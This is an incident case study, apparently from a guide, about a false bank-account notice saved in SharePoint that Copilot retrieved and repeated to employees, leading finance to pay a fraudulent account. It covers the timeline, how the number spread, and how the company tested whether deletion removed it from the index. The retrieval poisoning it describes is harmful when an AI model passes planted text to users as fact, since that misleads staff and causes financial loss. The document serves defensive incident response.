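| 3 March, 10:14 | The contractor saves the notice |
| 4 March | A project member saves a copy in OneDrive |
| 5 March | A clerk pastes the number from a Copilot answer into the payment checklist |
| 6 March | Another clerk emails the number to two buyers in purchasing |
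| 9 March | Copilot gives the number to one more employee, this time from the checklist; finance pays one invoice to the false account |
| 10 March, 14:32 | The clerk asks about the payment and sees that the register has a different number |
| 10 March, 14:50 | The supplier confirms by phone that the new number is false |
| 10 March, 15:10 | The investigator has saved the notice, and the administrator removes access to it |
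| 10 March, 15:20 | The administrator blocks the contractor's account; finance stops payments to the false account and warns accounts payable |
| 11 March, morning | The log and text searches find the recipients, the checklist, the OneDrive copy and the email |
| 11 March, 16:00 | Staff delete the notice, its copy and the email, correct the checklist and request reindexing |
| 12 to 18 March | The company runs test questions and checks the logs |
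| 18 March, evening | The company closes the case and sends everyone affected a full explanation |

Copilot accessed the notice in exchanges with 14 people, and 12 of them received the false number. One more employee got it from the checklist, and two buyers got it by email. A search for the notice alone would have missed these three, who bring the total to 15 recipients. The company also contacts the two people whose Copilot answers didn't contain the number, because they may still have followed the link, which makes 17 people in all. This total doesn't include project members who opened the file itself, but the company can identify them from the SharePoint records.

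The OneDrive copy, the checklist and the email, all created later, repeat the false number. RCD on the project site would not have covered any of them. On 10 March, finance asks the bank to recall the payment made the day before, which is more likely to succeed than a request made a week later.

On 11 March, after the investigator has preserved the chats, the 15 recipients also delete them and check their saved memories.

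### How many clean answers are enough

The tests after 11 March repeat the clerk's question and check the answer for the false number. Their usefulness depends first on which account is used. On the evening of 10 March, an ordinary account gets an answer without the false number because it no longer has permission to open the notice. That shows the containment works, but the answer would be the same whether or not the notice was still in the index.

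The investigator can test the deletion itself from their own account, which kept access to the notice. Suppose that shortly before deleting the file on 11 March, the investigator asks the question 20 times in new chats, and Copilot gives the false number in 12 of them, or 60 percent. This shows that the test can detect the notice. If the same account gets only clean answers after the deletion, the difference is good evidence that the deletion worked.

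If surviving poisoned text would produce the false number in a share *p* of runs, the chance that none of *n* independent runs produces the number is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next table shows how many clean runs bring that chance below 5 percent.

| Share of runs that would show the false number | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Four clean runs would be enough to rule out the original notice. But the company is mainly worried about a weaker source, such as a copy that ranks lower and only occasionally reaches the model. The number of runs depends on how rare an error the company is prepared to miss, and for bank details 1 percent seems a reasonable limit.

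The company spreads 300 test runs over the five working days from 12 to 18 March, because runs made in one afternoon would all search the index in the same state. It uses three accounts (the investigator's, one in accounts payable and one ordinary employee's) and four wordings of the question, among them "remittance details". It asks each wording five times a day from each account, which makes 60 runs a day. If the false number survives only where one of the accounts can reach it, only 100 of the runs could return it. If none do, they rule out a rate above about 3 percent. If the number also appears for only one wording, 25 runs could return it and the limit rises to about 11 percent.

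If any run returns a false number, the count restarts. The investigator then uses the audit record for that answer to find the next file to examine.

The logs of real questions provide more evidence with little extra work. Before the warning, Copilot accessed the notice in 31 exchanges over six working days, or about five a day. If the notice is gone, the log should show no such exchanges over the next five working days. If the notice were still available and employees kept asking at the same rate, about 26 exchanges would list it, so a count of zero would be very strong evidence that it was gone. But the warning has probably made employees ask Copilot less often. At a tenth of the old rate, only 2.6 exchanges would be expected, and the count would be zero about 8 percent of the time even with the notice still in place. The investigator also searches the text of new answers for the checklist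 and the false number.

Clean results cover only the accounts, questions and days that the company tested. Copilot keeps a separate memory for each user, so these results can't show that a clerk's memory is clean. Each of the 15 recipients should therefore ask the question once in a new chat from their own account. The tests would also have missed the OneDrive copy, which no test account could open. Only the text search found it, but a text search misses a number inside a scanned image or a claim worded differently.

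An organization with its own index can get firmer proof, because its developers can search the database for passages with the notice's source identifier or content hash, and for passages that contain the account number. If all of these searches return nothing, the known text is gone from the index, regardless of how the model answers. Copilot customers can't query the index this way. Their closest substitute is an eDiscovery search for the account number, which should return only the preserved evidence. However, Microsoft doesn't promise that eDiscovery and Copilot's search by meaning always reflect the same state.

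The company can close the case on 18 March if the 300 runs were clean, the logs no longer list the notice, the text search returns nothing unexpected, and any other vendor's index has completed a full sync since the deletion. It should then keep asking about the supplier in its daily test questions for some months, because somebody may have the notice on a laptop. Uploading it again would put the false number back into the index under a new author and date.
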